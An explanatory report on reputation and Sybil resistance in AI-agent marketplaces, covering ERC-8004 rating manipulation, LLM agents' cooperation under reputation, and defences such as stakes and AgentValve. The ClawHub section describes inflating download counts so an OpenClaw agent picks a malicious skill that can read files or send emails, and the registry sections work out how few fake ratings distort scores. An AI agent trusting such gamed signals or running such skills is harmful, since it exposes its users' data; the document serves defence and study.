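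When a company replaces the model behind its agent, a marketplace can carry over part of the agent's old record. Suppose the agent has 95 good and 5 bad reports, and the marketplace counts each as one tenth of a new report. The new version starts with the equivalent of 9.5 good reports and 0.5 bad ones, which gives a beta estimate of 10.5/12 = 0.88. If its first ten jobs bring six good reports and four bad ones, the estimate falls to 0.75. It would be 0.91 if the full record had been carried over, and 0.58 if none of it had. The right fraction depends on how similar the two versions are. The marketplace also needs a way to detect the change, such as the hashes in an attestation report.

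Reputation also depends on the task. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, point out that EigenTrust and similar methods assume fairly stable identities. These methods do not handle an agent whose code changes or whose behaviour differs between subjects. The paper proposes a separate reputation for each topic, and an identity that links the responsible user, the agent's code and a blockchain record for accountability. With separate scores, the translator could not use hundreds of good reports on restaurant menus to look reliable on technical manuals, though each score would rest on fewer reports.

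### Whether reputation makes AI agents cooperate

The argument for reputation depends on sellers responding to incentives, but language models may not respond as the theory predicts. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, tested groups of 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Some agents had instructions to favour the common good and others to favour themselves. The agents rated their partners after each encounter, could pass on gossip, and decided whom to deal with again.

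The reputation system raised cooperation from 9% to 93% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 19% to 85% in a voluntary energy-saving programme and from 17% to 98% in an investment game. Removing only the gossip lowered cooperation by two to four percentage points, so most of the effect came from the agents' own experience of their partners. A buyer choosing among five strangers has no such experience and depends on what others report.

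Tewolde and colleagues found a much smaller effect with a more varied set of six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They told each model to maximise its own points and had it play four games against partners that changed at random every round. The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0% (the payoff when everyone cheats) to 100% (the payoff when everyone cooperates).

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
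|---|---|
| Single game with a stranger | 7% |
| Reputation, with the partner's own recent actions visible | 32% |
| Reputation, with the histories of past partners also visible | 23% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that acts for players who delegate to it | 70% |
| Contracts with payments that depend on actions | 80% |

The models in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment did worse with the extra history, perhaps because they could not manage long histories well. In theory, the history should have helped, because a score based only on an agent's own actions treats refusing to deal with a known cheat as bad conduct. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) calls this approach "image scoring" and contrasts it with rules that also take the partner's reputation into account.

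Weak incentives did not cause the poor result either. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, cheating gains a player 1 point at once and, if it ends cooperation for good, costs 1 point in each later round. The chance of another round was 0.8, so the expected future loss was 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4 points. The models usually punished partners who had cheated in the previous round by cheating them, but they did not reward honesty. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. In the games with reputation, a shorter expected future slightly increased cooperation, although it should have reduced it.

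One likely reason the two studies' results differ is that agents in Ren and colleagues' study could drop a partner that cheated, while those in Tewolde and colleagues' study had to play whomever they met. If that is the reason, reputation should work better in a marketplace, where the manufacturer can hire someone else. But the studies also used different models, instructions and games, so comparing them cannot show whether choice of partner caused the difference.

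Agents may also be lenient raters. About 90% of the gossip in Ren and colleagues' energy-saving setting was positive. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), which studies cooperation in groups, finds that current language models are too forgiving when they judge reputations and can fail to prevent exploitation in the long run. Letting buyers' agents do the rating might therefore not stop the inflation that Filippas and colleagues found among human employers.

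## How reputation and popularity are faked

Every score in the previous section is based on reports, and a relying party often cannot tell who wrote them. Someone who wants to mislead the buyer's agent has four main options.

- Raise their own score. The principal of a bad translation agent opens 50 accounts and gives it five stars from each.
- Lower a rival's score. A translator invents complaints about missing chapters and posts them against the competitor ranked above it.
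- Buy an identity with a good record. A fraudster pays $200 for an agent's name and its 300 good ratings when the owner leaves the business.
- Inflate a popularity count. A script downloads a translation plug-in 4,000 times, which puts it at the top of the search results.

The first two usually require Sybil identities (many fake identities controlled by one party), since a marketplace would notice one customer posting 50 reviews. The last does not require anyone's opinion.

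### The three ERC-8004 registries

The best data on the first three attacks come from the ERC-8004 registries, because all their records are on public blockchains, where anyone can read them. The standard went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and has three parts.

- The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token. The token points to a registration file, in which the owner describes the agent and lists its service addresses.
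- The reputation registry stores feedback. Each record contains a number, up to two tags that name what the number measures, and an optional link to a file with details such as proof of payment.
- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as running a job again or verifying an attestation report. Xiong and colleagues found no deployment of it on the main networks by mid-May 2026.

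The identity tokens use the same format as digital collectibles, so an owner can sell one with ordinary trading software. On a transfer, the registry clears only the agent's payment address, so the new owner keeps the ratings. Transfers are public, so a careful buyer's agent could ignore all ratings from before the latest transfer, although some transfers are innocent, such as when a platform hands a new identity to its user.

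*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes a token that nobody can transfer. That would prevent open sales, but an owner could still sell the private key that controls the agent's wallet. Such a sale leaves no public trace, though the buyer has to trust the seller not to keep a copy of the key.

The rules on who can leave feedback became looser as the standard developed. In the first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an agent that accepted a task authorised the client to leave feedback. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The rule stopped strangers from posting complaints, but the later draft acknowledged that Sybil attacks were still possible, because an agent could authorise its own fake customers.

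The deployed version has neither restriction. Quicknode (2026), which runs a website for browsing the registries, explains that anyone except the agent's owner and approved operators can submit feedback with an Ethereum wallet. This is the only on-chain rule against self-review, and an owner can get around it by creating a second wallet and sending it a few cents for fees.

### What the registries contained

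Xiong and colleagues collected all registrations and feedback on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registrations and about 155,000 feedback records.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
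| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback without evidence of a transaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of manipulating a score | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left without flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Evidence of a transaction here means a reference to a payment or a task in the file attached to the feedback. Real customers may leave this out, so Xiong and colleagues also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment used by x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for services over the web. Only 6.2% of them had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. Someone who paid in another way or used a free service would also fail this test, so the result shows that most of the feedback is unsupported but doesn't prove that it is fake.

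Averaging the feedback can also be meaningless, because the numbers measure different things. On Base, 730 records list an agent's revenue, with values in the thousands, in the field other reviewers use for a score out of 100. Filtering by tag does not always solve this. Under the tag "review" on Ethereum, some reviewers apparently used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point scale, so a 5 could be the best possible rating or one of the worst.

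### How many fake ratings it takes

The reputation registry can calculate the mean of the ratings that a caller selects. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, so they add up to *nm*. An attacker adds one rating, *x*, and wants the new mean to be *t*:

(*nm* + *x*)/(*n* + 1) = *t*

Solving for *x* gives:

*x* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

If a translation agent has 100 ratings with a mean of 95, a competitor can lower the mean to 50 with one rating of 101 × 50 − 100 × 95 = −4,450. The registry accepts this rating because its only limit on the size of a rating is 10³⁸ in either direction. The most-rated agent in Xiong and colleagues' data had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its mean to zero. One rating can also raise a mean. An agent with four ratings and a mean of 60 can reach 95 with a rating of 5 × 95 − 4 × 60 = 235.

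Honest ratings don't protect against this attack, because the attacker can enter a larger number. But a site can easily block it by ignoring impossible values. Quicknode's website, for example, averages only ratings between 0 and 100.

With a highest possible rating of *V*, the attacker has to submit several top ratings. If *k* is the number of these, the new mean reaches *t* when:

(*nm* + *kV*)/(*n* + *k*) ≥ *t*

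Multiplying out and collecting the terms with *k* gives *k*(*V* − *t*) ≥ *n*(*t* − *m*), so the attacker needs:

*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*)/(*V* − *t*), rounded up

An agent with 20 ratings and a mean of 84 needs 12 new ratings of 100 to raise its mean to 90. At the median fees in the study, those 12 ratings would cost about three cents on Base and 66 cents on Ethereum. An agent with 2,000 ratings and the same mean would need 1,200 new ratings of 100, which would cost about $3.24 on Base.

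Most agents have far fewer than 2,000 ratings. The average rated agent had 2.0 on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BSC. Where ratings appeared to use a hundred-point scale, the median agent could reach 90 with one extra rating of 100, so the median cost of manipulation in the table is the fee for one rating. Between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the chain, needed five or fewer extra ratings.

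Lowering a rival's score can take far fewer ratings than raising one's own. On a scale of 0 to 100, reducing an agent's mean from *m* to *t* takes *n*(*m* − *t*)/*t* ratings of 0, where *n* is the number of ratings it already has. An agent with 100 ratings and a mean of 95 falls below 90 after six zeros, while an agent with 100 ratings and a mean of 85 needs 50 top ratings to reach 90. A buyer who only considers agents rated above 90 therefore makes sabotage more attractive than self-promotion.

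To show that manipulation could be profitable, Xiong and colleagues compare the cost of a fake rating on Base with the payments agents there had received. Among agents whose payments the researchers could trace, the median was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a fake rating. The comparison is rough because an attacker would gain only the extra profit from a better score. The low median also shows how small the market still is. But the fee for a fake rating does not rise with the price of the work, so the attack would cost no more if the agents were competing for $380 translation jobs.

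### Whether the flagged reviewers are fake

The highest figures in the study depend on a rule for detecting coordinated reviewers. A new wallet cannot submit feedback until someone sends it money for fees, so Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to the first wallet that funded it, then to that wallet's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source as probable Sybil identities.

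Unrelated people can also have the same first funder, because many people buy their first cryptocurrency on an exchange, which may pay thousands of customers from one wallet. Xiong and colleagues exclude funding by smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but don't describe excluding exchanges.

Platforms that pay their users' first fees could cause the same error. The study found platforms that register identities in bulk for others, including an account associated with Nookplot that transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to separate addresses. A monitoring service that uses 20 wallets to check whether agents respond would also be flagged, even though its coordinated reviews would be honest.

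False positives are a real concern with this rule. On Base, it flagged 92.6% of the feedback that cited a payment and the same share of the feedback that cited nothing. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a cited payment means little, since reviewers can enter whatever they like. But they traced 669 of the payment codes to actual payments, all but one of which went through a single marketplace's escrow account. Some reviewers may have paid their own agents or copied other people's codes. Alternatively, the rule may have flagged many genuine customers of that marketplace.

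The behaviour of the largest groups is stronger evidence than their funding. On BSC, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 reviews of just 312 agents, about three quarters of all feedback on that chain, and 73% of their scores were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and all but one then became inactive. An exchange's customers would be unlikely to behave this way. The rule ignores funding through smart contracts, which the Base operator used, so it can miss fake reviewers as well as flag real ones.

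A later count that does not use funding data also found that few addresses write most of the feedback. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since updated) counted 530,266 agent registrations on 16 chains by 1 September 2026. Only 21,872 addresses had given feedback, 7% as many as had registered agents. On BSC, 108 addresses had written 29,626 reviews, and on the Gnosis chain a single address had written every review there.

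It is fairly certain that a handful of parties control most scores on BSC, even if the funding rule is often wrong. The 73.5% figure for Ethereum is less certain, because reviewers there wrote only about five reviews each and a shared exchange could explain many of the links. Researchers could test the rule by applying it to wallets that have never reviewed an agent. If it flagged a similar share of them, the Ethereum figure would mean little.

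It is also unclear why people write these reviews. When Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged reviews, the median score of agents that still had feedback fell by 11 points on Ethereum, as one would expect if the flagged reviews were self-promotion. But it rose by about 9 points on BSC and barely changed on Base. The flagged reviews on Base also covered agents of every kind, including thousands without a registration file. Some people may be generating activity in the hope of getting free tokens later, which Shen and colleagues suspect is the reason for many of the registrations. The buyer's agent gets an uninformative score in either case.

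### The standard's defence

ERC-8004 requires callers to specify which reviewers count and lets them filter feedback by tag. Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the documentation of a programming library for the standard, repeats the warning that the list of reviewers must not be empty. The standard's designers did not intend the plain mean of feedback scores to serve as a trust signal. They left more complex scoring to services outside the blockchain and expected some of these to rate the reviewers. They believed the standard's contribution was to give feedback a common format and make all of it public.

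Xiong and colleagues reply that the expected systems for rating reviewers do not exist yet. Tags have no agreed meaning, and a service that calculates scores elsewhere must still start from the same unsupported feedback.

Choosing reviewers is hardest for a newcomer such as the manufacturer's agent, which knows none of them. It could satisfy the rule by listing everyone who has reviewed the translator, but that would produce the unfiltered mean. An algorithm like EigenTrust would have little data to use, because *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that agents rarely review each other. *AgentValve* (2026) warns against turning a global score directly into a payment decision, since nothing in the reputation system limits how much money the buyer could lose.

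Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the standard's proposers and make six recommendations for the next version.

1. Define a single test for whether an identity belongs to a live agent, and hide the others from search results.
2. Create a list of tags that gives each one a unit, a range and a direction, with one standard tag for overall ratings.
3. Use a median or a trimmed mean, enforce the range, and limit the influence of each reviewer. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
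4. Require each review to refer to a payment or task that others can verify. If this is too strict at first, show how many reviews have such evidence.
5. Make influence more expensive as the value at stake grows, for example with a deposit that reviewers lose if somebody successfully disputes their feedback.
6. Group reviewers by shared funding or verified identity, cap the influence of each group, and extend the ban on self-review to wallets funded by the owner.

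Nobody has yet tested these changes together. A median would neutralize the rating of −155,000, but it would do little to protect an agent with two honest ratings, because three fake ones would outnumber them. The sixth recommendation relies on the same evidence as the flag. If all the customers of one exchange counted as a single group, their honest reviews would share one capped vote.

### Fake downloads on ClawHub

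Download counts are even easier to misread than ratings, because downloading something doesn't mean endorsing it. Two experiments on ClawHub in early 2026 tested how well a fake count attracts real users. ClawHub is a public registry of add-ons, called skills, for OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot, then Moltbot), an AI agent that people run on their own computers. Skills contain instructions for the agent and sometimes programs for it to run, so a malicious skill can do much of what the agent can do, such as read files or send emails.

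"Anywhere a number implies trustworthiness, someone is gaming it," said Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher who faked the popularity of his own skill on ClawHub. The skill, called "What Would Elon Do?", promised to help people think like Elon Musk. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports that it displayed a message telling users it had harmlessly hacked them. O'Reilly told The Stack, in *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot Moltbot*, that he had inflated the skill's download count to more than 4,000. ClawHub did not check whether the same person was downloading it repeatedly. Developers in seven countries then installed it.

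The second experiment, in *Hijacking trust* by the security company Silverfort, used a more ordinary skill for managing Outlook email and calendars. ClawHub had by then limited repeated downloads, but Silverfort's researchers found a way to increase the counter that bypassed the limits. They requested more than 20,000 fake downloads, and within minutes the skill was at the top of its category. Over the next six days, users' agents ran it about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, including at several public companies. Each time, it sent Silverfort the user's name and the computer's domain name, but a real attacker could have taken passwords or files.

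One installation can run many times, so 3,900 executions may represent far fewer users. Neither experiment included an identical skill with an honest count, which would have shown how many people the fake downloads attracted. Still, a new skill from an unknown publisher probably would not have reached so many places in six days if it had not been at the top of the list.

Silverfort also asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent chose the researchers' own skill and explained that it had the highest score. This was a single trial, and an agent's explanation of its choice can be wrong, but ClawHub's code supports this one because the search score that the agent saw depended partly on the number of downloads. The agent also saw the skill's name and summary, which an attacker can word to appeal to it. People tend to choose what is already popular, and delegating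 the choice to an agent did not remove that bias because the search results already favored skills with more downloads.

Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March 2026, and OpenClaw's developers fixed it within 24 hours. But download counts can mislead even when the counter has no flaws. Tenable's *Download pumping* describes a test on npm, a large registry of JavaScript packages. Each new version of a package that the researchers published, with no change to its code, brought about 135 downloads, apparently from automated systems such as security scanners. At that rate, 30 new versions would bring about 4,000 downloads without any human users.

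### What malware scans missed

Inspecting a skill gives better evidence than counting its downloads. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* reports an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, which found 341 malicious ones (12%), 335 of them apparently from one campaign. *ClawdPwned* classed only 49 of 2,556 skills (2%) as likely malicious. Different dates or criteria may explain the gap, but it shows how much a "scanned" label depends on the scanner. One of the 49 let its user fake popularity by voting from many accounts while avoiding detection.

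Removing a bad skill may have little effect if its publisher can return. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026) describes a malicious skill named "clawhub" that had 7,743 downloads when it disappeared from the registry on 3 February. Later that day, a Snyk engineer found the attacker's new version, "clawdhub1". Republishing a skill under a new name is the simplest form of whitewashing, and the attacker lost a download count that was easy to rebuild.

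After reports of malicious skills in February, ClawHub added two automated checks, VirusTotal and ClawScan, and blocked downloads of skills that the checks classed as malicious. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the registry from February to May and found five malicious skills that the checks had not blocked. One included a file that exceeded the scanners' size limits. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Calculating the checks' failure rate would also require knowing how many malicious skills they blocked.

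JFrog's *Anatomy of a Deception* describes a skill that used the same trick, with a description file of about 22 megabytes. It was downloaded more than 5,000 times in less than three weeks, and automated scanners rated it either harmless or medium risk. A malicious skill that scanners miss can look safer than one that nobody has scanned. In May, an account published two malicious skills for users of TradingView, a service for following financial markets. In Unit 42's screenshot of the skills' ClawHub pages, one has the status "Review" and the other "Pass".

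## Limiting what fake identities can gain

A marketplace that cannot detect every fake review can still try to make fake identities less profitable. It can treat all of one principal's identities as a single identity, require each identity to put money at risk, or cap the total that buyers can lose to a group of identities. These remedies address problems that computer scientists and economists identified long before AI agents existed.

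### Why tests and vouching do not keep Sybils out

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines how a computer dealing with strangers over a network can tell whether two names belong to different parties. Without a trusted authority, the computer can test the names itself or rely on names it has already accepted. Douceur shows that neither method works in a large network.

Two parties can prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one party could not do alone. A marketplace might send each new reviewer a puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop a minute to solve, and accept only answers that arrive within that minute. An attacker whose server is as powerful as 500 laptops can solve 500 puzzles in that time and get 500 accounts. A harder puzzle would exclude honest people with laptops before it stopped the server.

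The marketplace would also have to test everybody at the same time. If it tests newcomers as they arrive, an attacker with one laptop can solve the puzzles in sequence and collect accounts indefinitely.

Vouching has similar weaknesses. Suppose the marketplace accepts anyone whom three existing reviewers vouch for. An attacker with three accounts can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with one laptop can succeed if honest reviewers test newcomers at different times. If there are 300 honest reviewers, the attacker can divide them into 100 groups of three and present a different name to each group in turn. Three honest reviewers then vouch for each name, so the marketplace accepts all 100.

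Douceur concludes that only a trusted authority can rule out Sybil identities in practice. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that this authority must make sure each party gets exactly one certificate, and that Douceur gives no method for this. His result is about keeping Sybils out, so it may still be possible to let them in and limit the damage.

### Why newcomers pay for free names

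Whitewashing takes only one identity at a time. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models it as a game in which players meet a random partner each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2 points, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets any points. Players can see everything a partner has done under their current name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

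Someone who cheats gains 1 extra point, drops the name and returns as a newcomer. If veterans treat newcomers well, this works every time. Veterans therefore have to treat newcomers badly enough to make starting again unattractive, which Friedman and Resnick call making newcomers "pay their dues".

The size of the dues follows from the payoffs. Suppose a tenth of the players leave each round, newcomers replace them, and veterans cheat newcomers with probability *q*. A newcomer has a 90% chance of meeting a veteran and loses 2 points if cheated (getting −1 instead of 1), for an expected loss of 1.8*q*. A veteran has a 10% chance of meeting a newcomer and gaining an extra point, which is worth 0.1*q*. Starting again therefore costs a veteran 1.9*q*. The cheat has a 90% chance of still being in the game next round, so cheating does not pay if:

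0.9 × 1.9*q* ≥ 1, or *q* ≥ 0.585

Veterans have to cheat newcomers more than half the time. This wastes about half a point per newcomer on average, because a newcomer loses 2 points when cheated and the veteran gains only 1. An average player stays for ten rounds and could earn 10 points with full cooperation, so the waste is about 5% of potential earnings.

Other rules can avoid this waste in theory. For example, all players could agree to stop cooperating for good as soon as anyone cheats, but then one malicious player or one honest mistake would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than dues do.

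The proof has two main steps. First, veterans must expect to earn enough more than newcomers that nobody gains by cheating and coming back under a new identity. Second, the least wasteful way to create this gap is for veterans to exploit newcomers, because part of what the newcomer loses goes to the veteran.

In a marketplace, dues can be a lower price. eBay buyers, for example, paid roughly 8% less when the postcard dealer sold under new names. By the same reasoning, a discount is less wasteful than restricting a new translation agent to tiny jobs, because the buyer keeps the money. However, the model assumes that players differ only in whether they cheat, and a small trial job also gives the buyer some evidence of a translator's skill.

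An agent whose score restarts after every update keeps paying a newcomer's dues, even if its principal is honest.

### Why the viewpoint of a score matters

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, extended the theory to reputation scores. As the computer scientist Traupman summarises their result, every symmetric system is vulnerable to Sybils. A system is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of reports and not on which identity is which.

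The earlier EigenTrust example shows why. Agents A, B and C exchanged translation work and finished with scores of 0.421, 0.316 and 0.263. Suppose C creates three fake agents, A′, B′ and C′, and has them report the same jobs with each other as A, B and C did. The two sets of reports are identical, so the algorithm gives each fake agent the same score as its original. Each original agent's score halves, and A and A′ tie for first with 0.21. C, which was last, now controls a joint-first agent that has done no translation work. An attacker can get a tie for first under any symmetric score by copying the whole market.

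A score calculated from a fixed viewpoint is not symmetric. Suppose the buyer's agent gives limited amounts of trust to agents it knows, and they pass limited amounts on to others. A stranger's score is the most trust that can flow to it from the buyer's agent. A′ gets zero because no honest agent has given any trust to the copied group. If C passes on some of the trust it has, no fake can receive more than C could, because any trust the fakes receive has to come through C.

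In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) credit Cheng and Friedman with showing that certain asymmetric scores are Sybil-proof, and propose stricter requirements. The drawback of such scores is that two buyers can get different scores for the same translator, and an excellent translator with no connection to the buyer scores zero.

### Counting each principal once

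If a marketplace knows which principal is behind each agent, it can give each principal one vote and one record. If one company's accounts leave 50 five-star reviews, they count as one review. A new agent starts with its principal's record, so whitewashing requires a new principal, not just a new key.

Banning principals from having several agents would be a mistake, because many have them for ordinary reasons. *AgentValve* examined 1,055 Ethereum addresses that owned registered agents and had exchanged money with other owners. Of these, 611 (57.9%) controlled more than one agent, and 71.6% of the payments involved at least one such owner. One person can have many addresses, so the share of people with several agents could be higher, and a marketplace that counted addresses would still count some principals more than once.

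Online communities have tried to solve a similar problem for humans with proof of personhood, which aims to give each person exactly one account. Ford and Strauss propose "pseudonym parties", which people attend in person to receive one virtual identity each. The check relies on each person having only one body.

An agent has no body to check in person, and its principal can start a thousand identical copies in a minute, so there may be no useful answer to how many agents exist. Proof of personhood can show that a human stands behind an agent, but that person may run a hundred others or may have sold the credential to a stranger. It therefore counts human principals rather than agents. It also does not count companies, since one owner can register several.

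Counting principals does not have to reveal who they are. Friedman and Resnick propose an identifier that each person can obtain only once for a given market. An intermediary checks the person's real identity and signs a new cryptographic key without seeing the key. Friedman and Resnick compare this to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the letter inside. The market can check the signature, but neither the market nor the intermediary can tell whose key it is.

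If only one person requests an identifier on Monday and one new identifier appears on Tuesday, the intermediary can guess that it belongs to that person. Friedman and Resnick suggest waiting a random time before using a new identifier. A translator with such an identifier could not escape a bad record in that market, but the manufacturer could not sue it over a leak, because nobody could find its name.

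### Stakes

A marketplace can instead require a stake. Let *G* be the gain from cheating, *p* the probability that somebody detects and proves it, and *S* the stake. If a caught cheat loses the stake but keeps the gain, the stake deters cheating when:

*pS* > *G*, or *S* > *G*/*p*

The figures in this table are hypothetical.

| Temptation | Gain | Chance of detection | The stake must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
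| Skipping a chapter to save computing costs | $20 | 50% | $40 |
| Charging for expert work and delivering worthless text | $500 | 25% | $2,000 |
| Selling the manufacturer's specifications | $10,000 | 5% | $200,000 |

No translator would stake $200,000 to win a $380 job. Stakes work best against cheating that is easy to detect, and better detection lowers the stake required. If random checks raised the chance of catching worthless text from 25% to 50%, the required stake would fall from $2,000 to $1,000.

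An agent can also make a stake ineffective by taking many jobs at once. Suppose one $2,000 stake covers ten simultaneous jobs, and the agent gains a total of $5,000 by cheating on all ten. The chance that at least one buyer detects the cheating is 94%, so the principal expects to lose about $1,890 of the stake, for an expected net gain of more than $3,000. The stake therefore has to grow with the number of open jobs, and the marketplace has to hold it until buyers have had time to complain.

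Someone also has to decide whether an agent has cheated. A program can check that every chapter of a translation arrived, but two competent reviewers may disagree about whether the translation is bad. A marketplace that earns a commission from sellers may be too lenient with them. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposed Ethereum standard, ERC-8033, in which a council of agents answers questions and has money at stake. If anyone can join such a council under several names, an attacker can fill it with fake identities.

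Mistaken verdicts make honest work more expensive. If a judge wrongly takes a $2,000 stake in 1% of jobs, an honest agent loses $20 per job on average, about 5% of the price of the manual. A dishonest buyer can exploit this by threatening to file a false complaint unless the translator gives a refund. Friedman and Resnick note that a non-refundable entry fee needs no judge, although honest newcomers never get it back.

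Entry fees and stakes both favour the rich. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters a hundred times less to wealthy players than to poor ones. Suppose participation is worth 10 points over an average player's stay, and cheating once gains 1 point. A fee worth about 1 point would deter a poor player from cheating and starting again. Deterring a wealthy player would take a fee at least a hundred times as large, which is ten times what a poor player could hope to earn.

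A stake burdens honest principals less than a fee because they get it back. At an interest rate of 10% a year, tying up $2,000 for a month costs about $17. But a freelancer who does not have $2,000 cannot take part. An insurer could put up the money, though it would have to judge whether the freelancer is trustworthy.

### AgentValve

AgentValve applies the idea of limited trust to payments. Its trust network consists of one-way links between agents, each with a maximum amount of money. To pay a stranger, a buyer needs one or more chains of links that lead to the stranger and together have enough free capacity. A program on the blockchain checks the chains, makes the payment and reserves the capacity used on each link until the buyer gives feedback.

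- After positive feedback, the program frees the reserved capacity and adds the amount of the payment to a direct link from the buyer to the seller.
- After neutral feedback, or none before the deadline, the program frees the capacity but adds nothing.
- After negative feedback, the program permanently removes the reserved capacity from every link on the chain.

In the paper's example, an attacker controls several identities, and honest agents have only two links to them. Each link has a capacity of 10, say $10. Suppose a buyer with access to both links pays one of the fakes $12. The payment fills one link and uses $2 of the other, leaving $8. If another buyer then tries to pay a different fake $9, the program rejects the payment. Together, honest buyers can have at most $20 at risk.

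The limit holds because every chain from an honest buyer to a fake seller must cross from the honest agents to the attacker's identities at least once. Each payment therefore reserves at least its full amount on the crossing links, and no two payments can reserve the same dollar of capacity. So the payments awaiting feedback, plus any further payments the network would accept, cannot total more than the capacity of those links.

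If the attacker creates 10,000 more fake identities and gives each a $1,000 link to all the other fake ones, the limit is still $20, because a buyer's payment has to get through the two $10 links first.

*AgentValve* confirmed this in a simulation with up to 10,000 added identities. The amount at risk stayed the same under AgentValve, but grew in proportion to the number of fakes under two simpler policies that based spending on the number or value of positive reports. This shows that the software follows the theorem, but the comparison was bound to favour AgentValve because the simpler policies had no defence against fake identities.

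#### Whether honest payments get through

To estimate how many honest payments the network would allow, the researchers built one from payments between owners of Ethereum agents from January to August 2026. They optimistically assumed that every past payment had satisfied the buyer. Even with that assumption, only 1.8% of possible buyer–seller pairs were connected by any chain of links.

Even between connected pairs, the system could carry only half of the test payments, despite generous limits of ten links per chain and eight chains per payment. For 44% of the payments, no route had enough capacity. The test payments were worth at most about $12, so payment for a $380 translation would usually be harder to route.

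A denser market could work much better. In an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, all the test payments got through under the same limits. Nobody knows whether a real market for agents will become that well connected.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. A payment over a direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in blockchain fees, roughly three times the cost of an ordinary token transfer. The paper treats direct payments as the common case because 87% of the payments in its data were between pairs that had dealt with each other before. A first payment to a stranger needs a longer chain of links. At the same prices, one chain of eight links costs about $0.11 to $0.56, and eight separate such chains cost about $0.67 to $3.36.

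#### Malicious complaints

An attacker can also destroy links between honest agents by paying through them as a buyer and then complaining. It first needs links into the honest part of the network, which it can get only by paying honest sellers and giving them positive feedback. If no chain can have more than *H* links, each dollar paid to honest agents can destroy at most *H* − 1 dollars of capacity between them. With a limit of six links, $100 in payments can destroy at most $500 of capacity.

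A chain designed as the worst case reached this limit exactly. In the network based on Ethereum payments, weak links along the way reduced the average damage to at most $3.60 per dollar. The attacker's true cost could be lower than its payments, since it may receive useful work or a refund in return.

Even a small amount of destruction can be serious in a sparse network. In a separate test that ignored link size, removing the single most important link disconnected 12% of the connected pairs. An attacker can also block capacity without a complaint by repeatedly making a payment and giving no feedback until the deadline.

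#### What the limit leaves out

The $20 limit applies at any one moment, so total losses over time can be much larger. An attacker can do honest work for months, gain capacity through good feedback and then cheat. If buyers discover a fraud only after the feedback deadline, the program has already freed the capacity for the attacker to use again. The limit also covers only payments. A translator that sells the manufacturer's specifications could cause far more than $380 in damage, and AgentValve would not count it.

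AgentValve starts its network with a set of agents it assumes are honest, called TrustRoots, whose links provide the first capacity. A new seller can buy a link from one of them by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity. An attacker who pays $100 gets a link worth $100, so stealing that amount once brings no profit. But an honest translator would have to pay a $380 fee to qualify immediately for a $380 job. It could instead pay a small fee and build up capacity through small jobs, which is another form of newcomer's dues.

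If a starting agent were dishonest, the attacker would already be inside the part of the network assumed to be honest, and the guarantee would not hold. AgentValve therefore depends on whoever chooses the starting agents, even though no central operator approves payments. This fits Douceur's conclusion that a system without any trusted authority cannot tell real parties from Sybils.

### Endorsement paths in ERC-8107

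ERC-8107, a proposed Ethereum standard, also uses chains of trust but doesn't attach amounts of money to the links. Agents endorse each other's names with "marginal" or "full" trust. A gatekeeper admits an agent if at least one chain of sufficiently strong endorsements leads from the gatekeeper to the agent.

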